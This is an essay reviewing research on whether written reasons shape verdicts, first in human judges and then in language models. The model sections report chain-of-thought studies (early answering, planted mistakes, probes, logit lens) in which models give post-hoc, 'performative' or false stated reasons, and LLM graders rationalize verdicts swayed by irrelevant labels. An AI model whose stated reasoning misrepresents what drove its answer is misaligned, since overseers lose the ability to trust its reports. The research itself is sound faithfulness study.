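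Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find out when the models settled on a verdict. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, they read the model's internal state as though it were about to give its verdict, and recorded which verdict that state favoured. They defined the commitment point as the earliest sentence after which the favoured verdict never changed. If models regularly committed before naming an authority, that would suggest the authority had not led them to the verdict.

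They found no such case, but they could hardly have found one with this test, because the models nearly always repeated the name of the article in their first sentence, and the first reading came at the end of that sentence. So the researchers also counted how often a model named the authority again after it had committed. On the human-rights cases, this rate ranged from 20 to 70 per cent and didn't track how much the verdict depended on the article. The largest model changed its verdict most often in the Supreme Court cases, 76.7 per cent of the time, but named the authority again in only 10 per cent of them.

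Sadhu and colleagues suggest that models first name the authority as boilerplate and then decide mainly from the facts. That would make the models rather like the judges in the realists' account, who respond to the facts and cite the law. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the researchers acknowledge that repeating a name is a crude sign of relying on it, and that they did not alter the authority's representation inside the model to see the effect.

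### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi asked models questions about films and people, then added the facts that the models said were missing from the options they rejected. In one question, Llama-3.1-8B had to say which of two films had the director who died later, choosing from six titles with short profiles. It said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place didn't change its choice.

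Most cases were less clear-cut. In one of the three main runs, with about 380 usable cases from three small models, the missing fact changed the choice in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7. That difference was still statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. The figures were 10 and 6 with three other models, and 32 and 15 with the original models choosing from six options instead of four. Neither of those differences was significant after the correction.

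Even in the successful run, supplying the fact rarely changed the outcome. A rejected option can have several defects, and repairing one may not make it the best choice. The landlord in the deposit dispute might produce an inventory and still lose for lack of photographs. The positive result may also have arisen because the sentences that supplied the missing fact read more naturally in context than the irrelevant ones. The effect weakened when Rastogi looked only at the pairs closest in naturalness. Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

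The study did find some stated reasons that were false. In about 32 per cent of the specific rejections, the stated reason was that a fact was missing when the profile contained it. Anyone can catch that kind of error by checking the profile, without an experiment. In a pilot, models explained a rejection by what an option lacked in 20.8 per cent of cases unprompted and 72.5 per cent when asked. Asking made almost no difference to how often their choices were correct.

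### The war-crimes appeal again

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, whereas the judges had responded to the defendant. According to a Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result could show either that human judges are fallible or that they are wiser than the machine.

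The result is fairly encouraging for stated reasons, because if GPT-4o cites the precedent in this appeal, it is citing something that affects its decisions. This doesn't contradict the "Doe v. Roe" result, because Posner and Saran changed what the precedent said, while Sadhu and colleagues changed only its name. Law students had also responded to the precedent rather than the defendant, so GPT-4o may have learned to treat a legal problem as an exam question.

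But this result comes from one case and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The judges' results changed a good deal when researchers tested more judges. A model unaffected by whether a general is remorseful could still be influenced by something the experiment didn't vary, such as the length of a brief or the order of the parties' arguments.

### Models that grade other texts

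Developers often use one language model to grade what others write. Such a grader compares two texts, picks a winner and explains its choice, much as an adjudicator does. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether labels that carry no evidence about quality affect graders' verdicts and explanations. Using a collection of 1,000 summaries, they showed graders pairs in which a language model had written one summary and an older program had assembled the other from sentences in the source.

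The grader saw each pair under several conditions: with no labels, with correct labels, with the labels swapped, and with an impressive but uninformative badge. In a further condition it saw swapped labels first and the correct ones afterwards. The summaries stayed the same throughout. Tapwal and colleagues call a grader "cue-invariant" if neither its rankings nor its explanations depend on the labels. For rankings, the condition is

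Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

where r is the ranking, X the texts and C the labels.

Their most useful measure uses only pairs where the verdict with swapped labels matched the verdict with no labels. If a grader's reasons depended only on the texts, they should also have stayed roughly the same. The researchers measured how much the wording of each explanation changed, and whether it moved closer to a description of the label the grader had seen. This separates rationalization in the reasons from bias in the verdict. In the deposit dispute, the equivalent would be telling a model that a solicitor had drafted the tenant's statement and finding that it still ruled for her, but now praised her "carefully structured argument".

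Tapwal and colleagues report substantial rationalization of this kind. They also found that wordy or confident-sounding text could sway graders' decisions and reasons. Some change in wording is not evidence of rationalization, since a model rarely explains itself in the same words twice. Their measure of closeness to the label is also crude, because it records which of two descriptions an explanation resembles more, but not by how much.

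It worked better to have the grader first write notes on each text, quoting passages from it. The grader can't edit the notes afterwards and has to score the texts from the notes alone before ranking them. Labels then had much less influence than when the grader simply chose a winner and explained why. The procedure makes it harder to invent reasons for a verdict already given, but it protects less against a grader that sees the label before it starts and lets the label influence which passages go into the notes.

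## Whether writing reasons changes a judge's verdict

A reason can come to determine the verdict because the judge has to write it down. Suppose the adjudicator in the deposit dispute dislikes the landlord's letter and means to rule against him. She starts to write that there was no inventory, checks the file for the details, finds a signed inventory, and rules for the landlord. Her dislike didn't decide the case because she had to write out her reasons. If this happens often, a duty to give reasons can improve verdicts even when judges begin with a hunch.

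### Opinions that "won't write"

Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge in Washington, wrote in 1995 that it is not uncommon for judges to change their reasoning, or even the result, midway through an opinion because "it just won't write". *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) quotes her and other judges who describe something similar. Charles Merrill thought that putting reasons into words exposes misconceptions and oversights. Richard Posner thought an argument that seems sound in the head may look half-baked on paper, partly because writers who reread their own text begin to wonder how others will react.

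Wald mentions changes of reasoning as well as changes of result, but only a change of result shows that writing affected the verdict. A change of reasoning may even be a bad sign. An adjudicator who finds that the inventory argument doesn't hold up in writing, and turns to the age of the carpet instead, may just be looking for an argument that supports the same verdict.

Judges also remember the drafts that failed. A draft that went smoothly leaves them nothing to report, whether the result was right or they had found a respectable argument for a wrong one. Liu and Li saw judges use a range of techniques to justify biased decisions, which suggests that judges can write respectable opinions for many wrong results.

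To test the judges' claim, researchers would have to record each judge's tentative verdict, randomly assign some judges to draft an opinion and others to spend the same time rereading the file, and then record the final verdicts. If writing matters, the judges who drafted should change their minds more often, and mostly towards the better-supported result. Research comparing written with spoken reasoning doesn't settle the question. The evidence reviewed in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather 2008) doesn't show which suits which type of case. Liu cites experiments in which more reflection made people worse at an aesthetic task and less happy with things they had chosen, but sets these aside on the ground that judging is mainly analytical. That seems right for applying a deadline, but less obviously right for deciding whether to believe the tenant about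 the stain.

### Votes that change after the conference

The US Supreme Court comes closest to keeping a record of verdicts before and after drafting. The justices vote in a private conference after hearing a case. One member of the majority then drafts an opinion and circulates it, and any justice may switch sides until the Court announces its decision. Records of many conference votes survive in justices' private papers.

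In 1968, J. Woodford Howard used the papers of Justice Frank Murphy, who served in the 1940s, to argue that almost every major decision of that period went through a significant change in someone's vote or in the opinion's wording before it was made public. In a 1996 study of the Court under Chief Justice Burger (1969–86), Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck found that justices changed fewer than one vote in ten. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Howard also counted changes of wording, and with nine votes in every case even a low rate of switching affects many cases.

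Drafting an opinion sometimes plainly changes a judge's mind. Justice Anthony Kennedy was writing a majority opinion that would have allowed prayers at a school graduation when he told a colleague that "my draft looked quite wrong". He changed sides, and in *Lee v. Weisman* (1992) the Court ruled five to four against the prayers.

However, most of the justices who switch are not writing the majority opinion. A justice may find someone else's draft persuasive, or agree to join it if the author removes a passage. A justice on the losing side may decide that a dissent isn't worth the trouble. Maltzman and Wahlbeck found that justices who had been in the minority at conference were much more likely to switch than those in the majority, as we would expect if justices bargain and want to present a united court. If having to write out the reasons were the main cause, the justices writing the opinions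 should switch unusually often. Bargaining can also reverse the influence that the "won't write" theory describes, because the author rewrites the reasons to secure a vote.

An adjudicator who sits alone has no colleagues to bargain with, so it would be easier to tell why she changed her mind. But usually nobody has recorded what she thought before she started writing.

### Reasons before the verdict, or after it

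Liu tested the effect of order on serving judges from Zhejiang, a province in eastern China, who were attending courses at a judges' college. The first experiment used a case in which a motorcyclist hit and injured a lawyer while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital after her waters broke. The lawyer, who worked at an international firm, claimed 229,369 yuan for earnings lost while in hospital. That was about three years' pay for the motorcyclist, who earned 6,200 yuan a month. He was fully at fault, and Liu takes the law to require full compensation, but sympathy for him favours a reduction.

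One group of judges wrote their reasons on one web page and gave their verdict on the next, while the other group gave the verdict first and then the reasons.

| | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who gave a verdict | 37 | 44 |
| Awarded full compensation | 24 (65%) | 14 (32%) |
| Average award, in yuan | 183,490 | 138,402 |
| Average confidence in the decision | 56% | 69% |

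The gap in full awards is 33 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 12 to 54, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The judges who decided first were also more confident, and Liu suggests that they convinced themselves of a decision they had already made.

The experiment varied the instructions as well as the order. The reasons-first judges had to answer two questions, about the legal basis of the plaintiff's claim and of the defendant's. The other judges were told, after deciding, only to write down their reasoning. The reasons-first judges had therefore just been thinking about the law and both parties' claims when they decided, which could have affected their verdicts even if they had answered the questions silently.

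Another of Liu's experiments makes this more plausible. Judges considered a case in which a dying man had left 40,000 yuan to his mistress, although his estranged wife had nursed him through his illness. Before deciding whether the gift was valid, some judges had to explain a difficult, unrelated concept from German property law. Of these 40 judges, 27 upheld the gift in full, compared with 17 of the 37 who did not have to explain the concept. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, at least before Liu adjusts for the judges' backgrounds. If it is real, reminding judges of legal technicalities can push them towards the formal rule even when they give no reasons for their verdict.

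Wald described judges who had already reached a view and then abandoned it when they couldn't justify it in the written opinion. The motorcycle case also doesn't quite test this, because Liu didn't ask the reasons-first judges what they thought before they began writing. We therefore can't tell how many changed their minds and how many hadn't yet decided.

### The robbery victim who took bribes

Liu's next set of experiments tested whether writing reasons protects judges from an improper influence. In the case the judges read, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them and knocked them down, and one died. The 145 judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter because she had gone too far, and what sentence to give. Some judges also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a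 bribe she had solicited the same day. According to the file, a separate trial would deal with the bribe, so it should not have affected their decisions in this one.

Liu had some judges decide directly, some write reasons first, and some wait one minute before deciding. The table shows the average sentence in years for each group.

| Procedure | Bribe mentioned | No bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
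| Decide directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.3 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.3 |

Mentioning the bribe clearly affected the sentences given by judges who decided directly. Among judges who wrote first, the gap in sentences was about a year smaller, but that reduction has a standard error of about half a year, which leaves it just short of statistical significance. Mentioning the bribe also raised the conviction rate by about 15 percentage points among judges who decided directly and 14 among those who paused, but lowered it by 3 among those who wrote. None of these differences in convictions was statistically significant.

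For sentences, pausing worked about as well as writing reasons. Judges who paused spent an average of 284 seconds on the case, compared with 322 for those who wrote reasons and 206 for those who decided directly. Writing may therefore work mainly by slowing judges down, which a court could achieve with less effort.

Liu asked the judges to write down what might justify a verdict of legitimate self-defence and what might justify a conviction, so they had to argue both sides, unlike a judge writing an ordinary opinion. In the deposit dispute, the equivalent would be an adjudicator who has to set out the best case for both the landlord and the tenant before she rules.

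Liu also tested whether writing reasons makes judges ignore things they should consider. The judges sentenced an unpaid waiter who had stolen 23,172 yuan from coworkers. Some learned that he had recently been in prison for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. Those judges gave sentences about a year longer, whichever procedure they followed. Liu concludes that writing reasons weakens improper influences but not proper ones, which would support the case for giving reasons.

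That conclusion goes too far, because the writing task had changed. In the theft case, Liu asked judges to explain why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate, so they were defending a single result that they may well have already chosen. Their confidence rose slightly, from 70 to 76 per cent, whereas writing had lowered confidence in the robbery case. Liu attributes the difference to the lack of conflict between feeling and law in the theft case. But arguing for a chosen result may just as well make judges surer of it without changing it. In that case, one-sided writing would also have left any influence of the bribe in place. The experiment also ended with only 36 sentences from judges who wrote first, compared with 49 and 46 under the other procedures. If some judges gave up when they saw the writing task, those who stayed may have been more careful.

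### When the rule seems unfair

Writing reasons might weaken proper considerations, such as fairness, as well as improper ones. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, ran four experiments on cases in which the formal rule conflicts with the fairness of the situation. For example, the rule might be that a landlord with no inventory always loses, but this landlord's inventory burned in a fire and the tenant has been boasting about ruining the carpet. Katz and Zamir call such cases hard, and cases without this conflict easy. They tested whether having to give reasons makes decision-makers less willing to bend the rule.

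Katz, summarizing his own research, says that judges who justify their decisions in writing tend to keep closer to formal legal norms and rely less on their sense of what is equitable. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026), who registered their plans in advance, likewise treat a response to reason-giving as a difference between people and language models. The direction of the effect matches Liu's motorcycle case.

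The experiments also tested how precedents affect later verdicts, and whether giving reasons changes those effects. If an earlier court bent the rule for the landlord whose inventory burned, a later adjudicator might bend it for one who never made an inventory. An earlier decision that applied the rule in an easy case might also make a later adjudicator stricter in a hard one. This matters because a written opinion may change the next verdict as well as the one it explains.

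Whether greater formality is an improvement depends on the case. Liu calls full compensation the law-abiding result, but many people would think better of a judge who reduced the motorcyclist's debt. The finding is more clearly encouraging about whether stated reasons affect verdicts, since legal reasons seem to have more influence when the person deciding has to write them down. But the change need not come from better thinking. A judge who has to write may drop "This would be unjust," even if it is a good reason, because it is harder to put in an opinion and defend than "The rule requires an inventory."

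(The "won't write" effect is sometimes described as a filter that removes bad grounds. On this evidence it may remove grounds that are merely awkward to state.)

### Tests with weak or no effects

A Swedish experiment gives much less support to reason-writing. For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to professional judges and to lay judges, members of the public who sit alongside them. In the case it described, a man accused of assault claimed self-defence, and one witness had recently been in prison for weapons offences. The judges had to say how far the conviction counted against the witness's credibility. Roughly half of the questionnaires first asked for reasons why it would and why it would not.

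Among the professional judges, 79 per cent of those who gave reasons thought the conviction irrelevant, compared with 76 per cent of those who didn't. None of the 96 who gave reasons thought it clearly or strongly relevant, while 7 of the other 143 did. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87 per cent probability that giving reasons reduced the weight of the conviction, which they call weak evidence at best. For the 372 lay judges the probability was 38 per cent, so giving reasons may, if anything, have increased the weight they gave it.

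The judges showed little bias to begin with, so the technique had little to correct. Many more professional judges returned the short questionnaire than the one that asked for reasons, and Zenker and colleagues excluded anyone who was asked for reasons but gave none. They note that busy or cautious judges may have been less likely to reply, and that the technique may work differently on them.

Which errors reason-giving can correct may depend on where they come from. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) compared reason-giving with cost-benefit analysis, in which the decider lists and weighs a policy's costs and benefits. They tested whether each reduces three known biases in a representative sample of Americans. People judge a policy differently when someone describes the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain. They also favour policies that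 their own party proposes, and they pay too little attention to scale, such as the size of the benefits.

Giving reasons made people noticeably more sensitive to scale but had almost no effect on party loyalty. Cost-benefit analysis did reduce party loyalty, apparently because people attempted the analysis and not because they got the sums right. Combining the two procedures reduced the gain-or-loss effect more than either did alone. Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure helps only when it interrupts the mental process that produces the bias. On their account, giving reasons can counter a quick emotional reaction but is less useful once a preference has begun to distort how someone reads the evidence.

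Members of the public answering a survey are a poor substitute for judges, particularly on political questions, where legal training seemed to protect the judges in Kahan's experiment from bias. But if the suggestion is right, giving reasons will do little to counter coherence-based reasoning, because a judge whose reading of the file has already shifted towards one side will find it easy to write reasons for that side.

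Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, asked some respondents in Britain to give reasons before stating their views on six political issues. Giving reasons again had very limited effects on how consistent, stable or polarized the views were. Most people have met these issues before and may already have settled opinions and ready arguments. A judge who has heard many deposit disputes may be in much the same position.

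### Who is asking, and when

Psychologists have studied the closely related question of whether people judge better when they expect to have to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that the expectation helps only if people learn of it before they form a view and don't know what the audience thinks. The audience must also be well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with how people reached the judgment than with the result, and entitled to ask for an explanation.

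People who expect to explain a decision to an audience whose views they don't know tend to criticise their own thinking in advance, because they can't predict the objections. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards it. If they learn only after committing themselves that they must explain, they mostly look for arguments in their own defence. Accountability can even do harm, since someone anxious to overlook nothing may give weight to irrelevant details.

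Judges satisfy some of these conditions. They know from the start that they will have to give reasons, and an appeal court is expert and entitled to ask for them. But judges often know what that court thinks, like the adjudicator who ruled for the tenant to avoid a reversal. Appeal courts also care mostly about whether the result was right. And a judge may have voted in conference, or told the parties who won, before she writes her reasons.

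Liu's fourth experiment tested a form of accountability and found no effect. In the case the judges decided, a man had drowned while saving a boy, and his insurer refused to pay because he had put himself in danger. Some of the judges were told that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions anonymously. These judges ordered full payment in 16 of 25 cases (64%), and the others did so in 18 of 29 (62%). The result provides little evidence about real publication, in which a judge signs her opinion and colleagues, lawyers and newspapers can criticise her by name.

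Evidence from real decisions is scarce, partly because courts rarely introduce a duty to give reasons for some cases and not for similar ones. US government purchasing allows such a comparison, because officials who awarded certain contracts without competition had to publish their reasons only if the contract was worth more than a set amount. Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, compared contracts above and below that amount and found that the duty had a substantial effect. These officials were not judges, but they were making real decisions in their own jobs, and their reasons were public.

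Together, Liu's experiments and the accountability research imply that a rule requiring reasons should above all get their timing right. If the rule requires only that every verdict come with reasons, an adjudicator can decide first and write them afterwards. A stricter rule could require her to set out the best case for each side before she records even a provisional view. Liu proposes something similar for jurors, who would write down their reasons privately before discussing the case. Those reasons would not be published. Nobody else needs to read the reasons if the benefit comes from the effect on the writer.

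Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because opinions nearly always give the reasons before the result, whichever the judge reached first. It might also take effect too late, since most of the shift in the coherence experiments came before the verdict. An adjudicator asked for reasons just before her formal verdict may already be committed without knowing it. She would do better to write down the arguments on each side as she comes to them.

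### Opinions that someone else drafts

Any effect that writing has on a judge is presumably weaker if someone else writes the opinion. In the passage that Liu quotes, Posner says that writing links the unconscious to the pen and that the link "is lost to the judge who does not write". By that standard, many American judges have lost it. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, notes that law clerks draft the vast majority of opinions, and calls the results "ratified rationalizations", meaning justifications that someone else writes first and the judge endorses afterwards. The reasons in such an opinion may still be the judge's real ones if she gave the clerk a full account of them, but she hasn't tested them by writing.

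Judges who delegate the writing of reasons may even reinforce their biases. Liu found this in a later experiment, reported in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), in which judges delegated the writing much as they would to a clerk. One possible explanation is that a judge has to commit to a result before she can tell someone else what to write. She might also expect the drafter to find the arguments, and so feel less need to check that they exist.

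When a judge delegates the writing of an opinion, a good clerk can restore some of the check that writing it herself would provide. If the clerk spends two days on a draft and reports that the cases don't support the result, the judge hears this from someone who had less reason than she did to want them to. This depends on the clerk being willing to bring bad news and on the judge not yet having told anyone how she will rule.

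Language models make drafting even easier. Re describes how Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise an area of law and put the paragraph in his judgment. Birss said that he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same thing himself. An expert probably loses little by checking a paragraph on settled law instead of writing it. But a judge may be wrong to think she knows the answer, and as Wald pointed out, some judges discover this when they try to write it down.

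The "won't write" check works only if a bad argument is harder to write than a good one. Re expects AI tools to weaken that connection until they could supply a persuasive opinion for virtually any conclusion in a contested case, and he predicts that judicial writing will often become less deliberative. If the adjudicator asks a model for reasons why the landlord should lose, and it produces three fluent pages whether or not he had an inventory, she learns nothing about the strength of the case from the fact that the opinion could be written. She could ask for the best opinion on each side before deciding, which would be close to the exercise Liu set in the robbery case. But unlike Liu's judges, she would be reading the arguments instead of working them out herself.

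## Whether writing reasons changes a language model's verdict

Judges report that they sometimes change their minds because they cannot write an opinion that justifies their initial decision. Writing reasons could also change a language model's verdict, but only if the model writes them before the verdict, because it computes each new token from the text before it.

### Three arrangements

Anyone who uses a model to decide deposit disputes can ask for its answers in three ways.

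| Arrangement | What the model writes | Can the written reasons affect the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | "Tenant." | There are none |
| Verdict, then reasons | "Tenant. There was no inventory." | No |
| Reasons, then verdict | "There was no inventory. Tenant." | Yes, but they need not |

If a language model gives its verdict first, the reasons it writes afterward can't affect that verdict. The request for reasons still could, because it is already in the prompt when the model gives its verdict. Similarly, a judge may decide differently because she expects to have to explain herself. Comparing verdict-only answers with verdict-then-reasons answers shows whether the request changes the verdict. Comparing verdict-then-reasons answers with reasons-then-verdict answers shows whether writing the reasons first changes it.

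Many recent models write a long chain of thought before they answer, often out of the user's sight, which complicates the comparison. Such a model may write several pages of reasoning before returning the single word "tenant". Unless the tester switches that reasoning off, the model reasons before its verdict in all three arrangements, and this alone may make the results differ little.

### Counting changed verdicts

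Models usually select their tokens partly at random, so a model's verdicts can differ between two runs of the same prompt. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 deposit disputes, asking once for the verdict only and once for reasons first, and the verdicts differ in 12 disputes. The tester then repeats the verdict-only run, and the two verdict-only runs differ in 7. About 7 differences would therefore probably have appeared even if writing reasons had no effect, so only the excess of 5 disputes in 100 is evidence that writing reasons changed verdicts.

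That evidence is weak because the excess has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could easily have produced it. With 1,000 disputes and the same rates, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and chance would almost never produce an excess of 5 points. Even then, the tester couldn't tell which verdicts changed because of the reasons.

Subtracting the verdict-only variation is a sensible first check, but it can hide a real effect. For a single dispute, let p be the tenant's chance of winning when the model gives only a verdict, and q her chance when it writes reasons first. The chance that two runs disagree is then

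- 2p(1 − p) for two verdict-only runs
- 2q(1 − q) for two reasons-first runs
- p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for one run of each kind.

If p is 70 per cent and q is 90 per cent, two verdict-only runs disagree 42 per cent of the time, but one run of each kind disagrees only 34 per cent of the time. Writing reasons raised the tenant's chance by 20 points, yet the excess is negative, because the reasons also made the verdicts steadier. The remedy is to run the reasons-first version twice as well, and subtract the average of the two kinds of ordinary variation:

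p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

This is zero only if writing reasons leaves the tenant's chance of winning unchanged. If the two reasons-first runs differed in 5 of the 100 disputes, the average ordinary variation would be 6 and the excess would be 6. Writing reasons could have completely reversed the verdict in 6 disputes, or shifted the tenant's chance by 50 percentage points in 24. Running each dispute many times would show which happened.

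An excess may also be unrelated to the reasons. Asking for reasons changes the wording of the prompt, and Sadhu and colleagues found that rewording alone can change a model's verdicts, so the tester should include a reworded prompt that asks only for a verdict. Writing any text before the verdict also lets a model do more computation. To control for this, the tester can have the model first write an irrelevant passage of the same length, which serves the same purpose as the one-minute pause in Liu's robbery case.

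### Models compared with people

Katz and Zamir made the most direct comparison between models and people. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases in which the legal rule conflicts with fairness. In about 50,000 decisions across six experiments, requiring reasons had little effect on the models but a larger effect on the people.

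This may be partly because the models' verdicts were already too uniform to change much. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Having to write reasons seems to make people more inclined to follow the formal rule, but a model that already rules against the landlord with the burned inventory almost every time can hardly become stricter. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's, so few cases were close enough for writing reasons to change the outcome. *AI and the Law*, Katz's summary of his research, describes similar rigidity in contract disputes, where GPT-4o almost never shares a loss with a partner in real hardship, though people sometimes do.

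Asking the models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would decide, did make their verdicts somewhat less formal, but asking for reasons had little effect. A better test of reason-giving would use disputes on which a model's verdict-only answers are split, since those answers could shift in either direction.

Precedents had little effect on the models either. This looks inconsistent with the war-crimes appeal, in which GPT-4o followed the precedent closely. Perhaps precedents affect a model mainly when the rule is in doubt, as it was in the appeal. Developers have since replaced all three models Katz and Zamir tested, and newer ones may respond differently.

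### Cutting short and corrupting the reasoning

Comparing arrangements can show that writing reasons affects the verdict, but not which reasons affect it. To find that out, researchers alter the reasoning itself. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, describes several ways to do this, and much of the later work builds on it.

In one test, called early answering, the researchers cut a chain of thought short at successive points and make the model answer at once. If it rules for the tenant after one sentence and after all ten, the last nine probably didn't determine the verdict. To get a single score, they plot how often the early answer matches the final one and measure the area above the curve. Suppose the match is 60 per cent with no reasoning, then 80, 90, 95 and 100 per cent after each successive quarter of the reasoning. The curve's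 average height is about 86 per cent, so the area above it is about 14 per cent. A larger area would mean that the answer depended more on the reasoning.

Another test adds a mistake to the reasoning. A second model rewrites one sentence so that it is wrong, and the first model continues from there. In the deposit dispute, "there was no inventory" might become "the landlord supplied a signed inventory". If the model still rules for the tenant, the sentence may not have affected the verdict. But the model may also have noticed the error and corrected it, in which case it was using its reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) studies what such recoveries reveal about faithfulness. A tester therefore has to read what follows the planted mistake, to see whether the model corrects it ("Actually, the file contains no inventory") or goes straight on to "tenant".

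A third test is to paraphrase the reasoning. If the verdict changes when the meaning hasn't, the verdict depended on something in the wording that a reader wouldn't recognise as a reason.

According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), Lanham and colleagues found that the amount of post-hoc reasoning varied widely and that larger models tended to be less faithful, meaning that their answers depended less on the reasoning they wrote. This may be because larger models can solve more problems without writing anything down.

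Those models predate the ones that developers train to reason at length. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied early answering to three of the newer kind, on problems in maths, logic and science. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in its answer at that point. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises confidence the most:

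i* = the sentence i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Confidence usually rose in a single jump. In the model gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through that model's reasoning, depending on the set of problems, but only 13 to 23 per cent of the way through a Gemma model's. Much of the text after the boundary read like careful checking, with doubts and second looks at the answer.

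Scalena and colleagues then corrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems, shifting some of the numbers by up to five. The table shows how often the model kept its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The reasoning before the boundary clearly mattered more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers corrupted the text before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, whereas a model with corrupted later text still had all its sound earlier reasoning to rely on. Changing half the numbers in the later text still altered more than a quarter of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of that text as having little to no effect.

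Scalena and colleagues also dropped every case that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every case in which reasoning raised the model's confidence only modestly. Their results therefore describe how reasoning works when it helps, and we can't use them to estimate how often it makes no difference from the start.

### Reading an answer before the model writes it

If a researcher makes a model answer halfway through its reasoning, the model may not have already reached that answer. A judge interrupted while writing her opinion could also name a winner, but might still have changed her mind by the end. Researchers have therefore looked in the model's internal activity for the answer as it forms.

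One method is the logit lens. The last step of a model's computation turns a list of numbers into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers apply this step to the numbers from an earlier layer, or partway through the model's reasoning, and see how much probability each answer gets. Another method is a probe, a small program trained on many recordings of a model's internal activity to predict its final answer. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so its success doesn't show that the answer was already fixed.

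In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with forced answers and with a separate language model, which was given only the reasoning text and used to check whether that text had indicated an answer yet. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions, some that mostly required recalling a fact and others that were graduate-level science problems with several steps.

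On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers often identified the final answer from the start, long before a reader of the text could. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90 per cent confident from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the science problems, the probe started near chance, and its accuracy rose at roughly the same rate as the text reader's. Boppana and colleagues measure the gap between the two rates of improvement, where zero means that the probe and the text reader improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science problems. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

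Sometimes the reasoning visibly changed the answer. When asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent. The model then wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Boppana and colleagues say that such reversals and moments of realisation appear almost exclusively when the model's internal confidence shifts a lot. Their counts show a weaker link. These moments were a little less than half as common in responses where the probe was confident throughout as in the rest, and they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence.

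Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid the need for a trained probe. At each token, they calculate how probable the model makes each possible wording of the verdict, and take the difference in logarithms:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

In the deposit dispute, "tenant" and "landlord" would replace "yes" and "no". Zhang and colleagues count the model as committed once δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, a probability of about 88 per cent, and never switches back before the verdict appears. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write a few lines before giving its verdict on simple arithmetic questions, such as whether four numbers add up to an even total. On average, its preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which came after about 37 to 54 tokens.

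Some of that lead may only reflect the format, since a model that has finished the sum still has to write the remaining lines before the verdict. δ also tracked the answer the model would give even when that answer was wrong, and on one task the model was right only 84 per cent of the time. When Zhang and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to shift δ, the written answer didn't reliably change. δ is therefore a better indicator of when a preference forms than of what produces the verdict.

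Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models with up to 32 billion parameters. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30 per cent and whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two matched on 61.9 per cent of steps. In 58 per cent of the detected mismatches, the most common type, the text continued to look like deliberation while the logit lens reading hardly changed. Replacing the text of these steps made almost no difference to accuracy.

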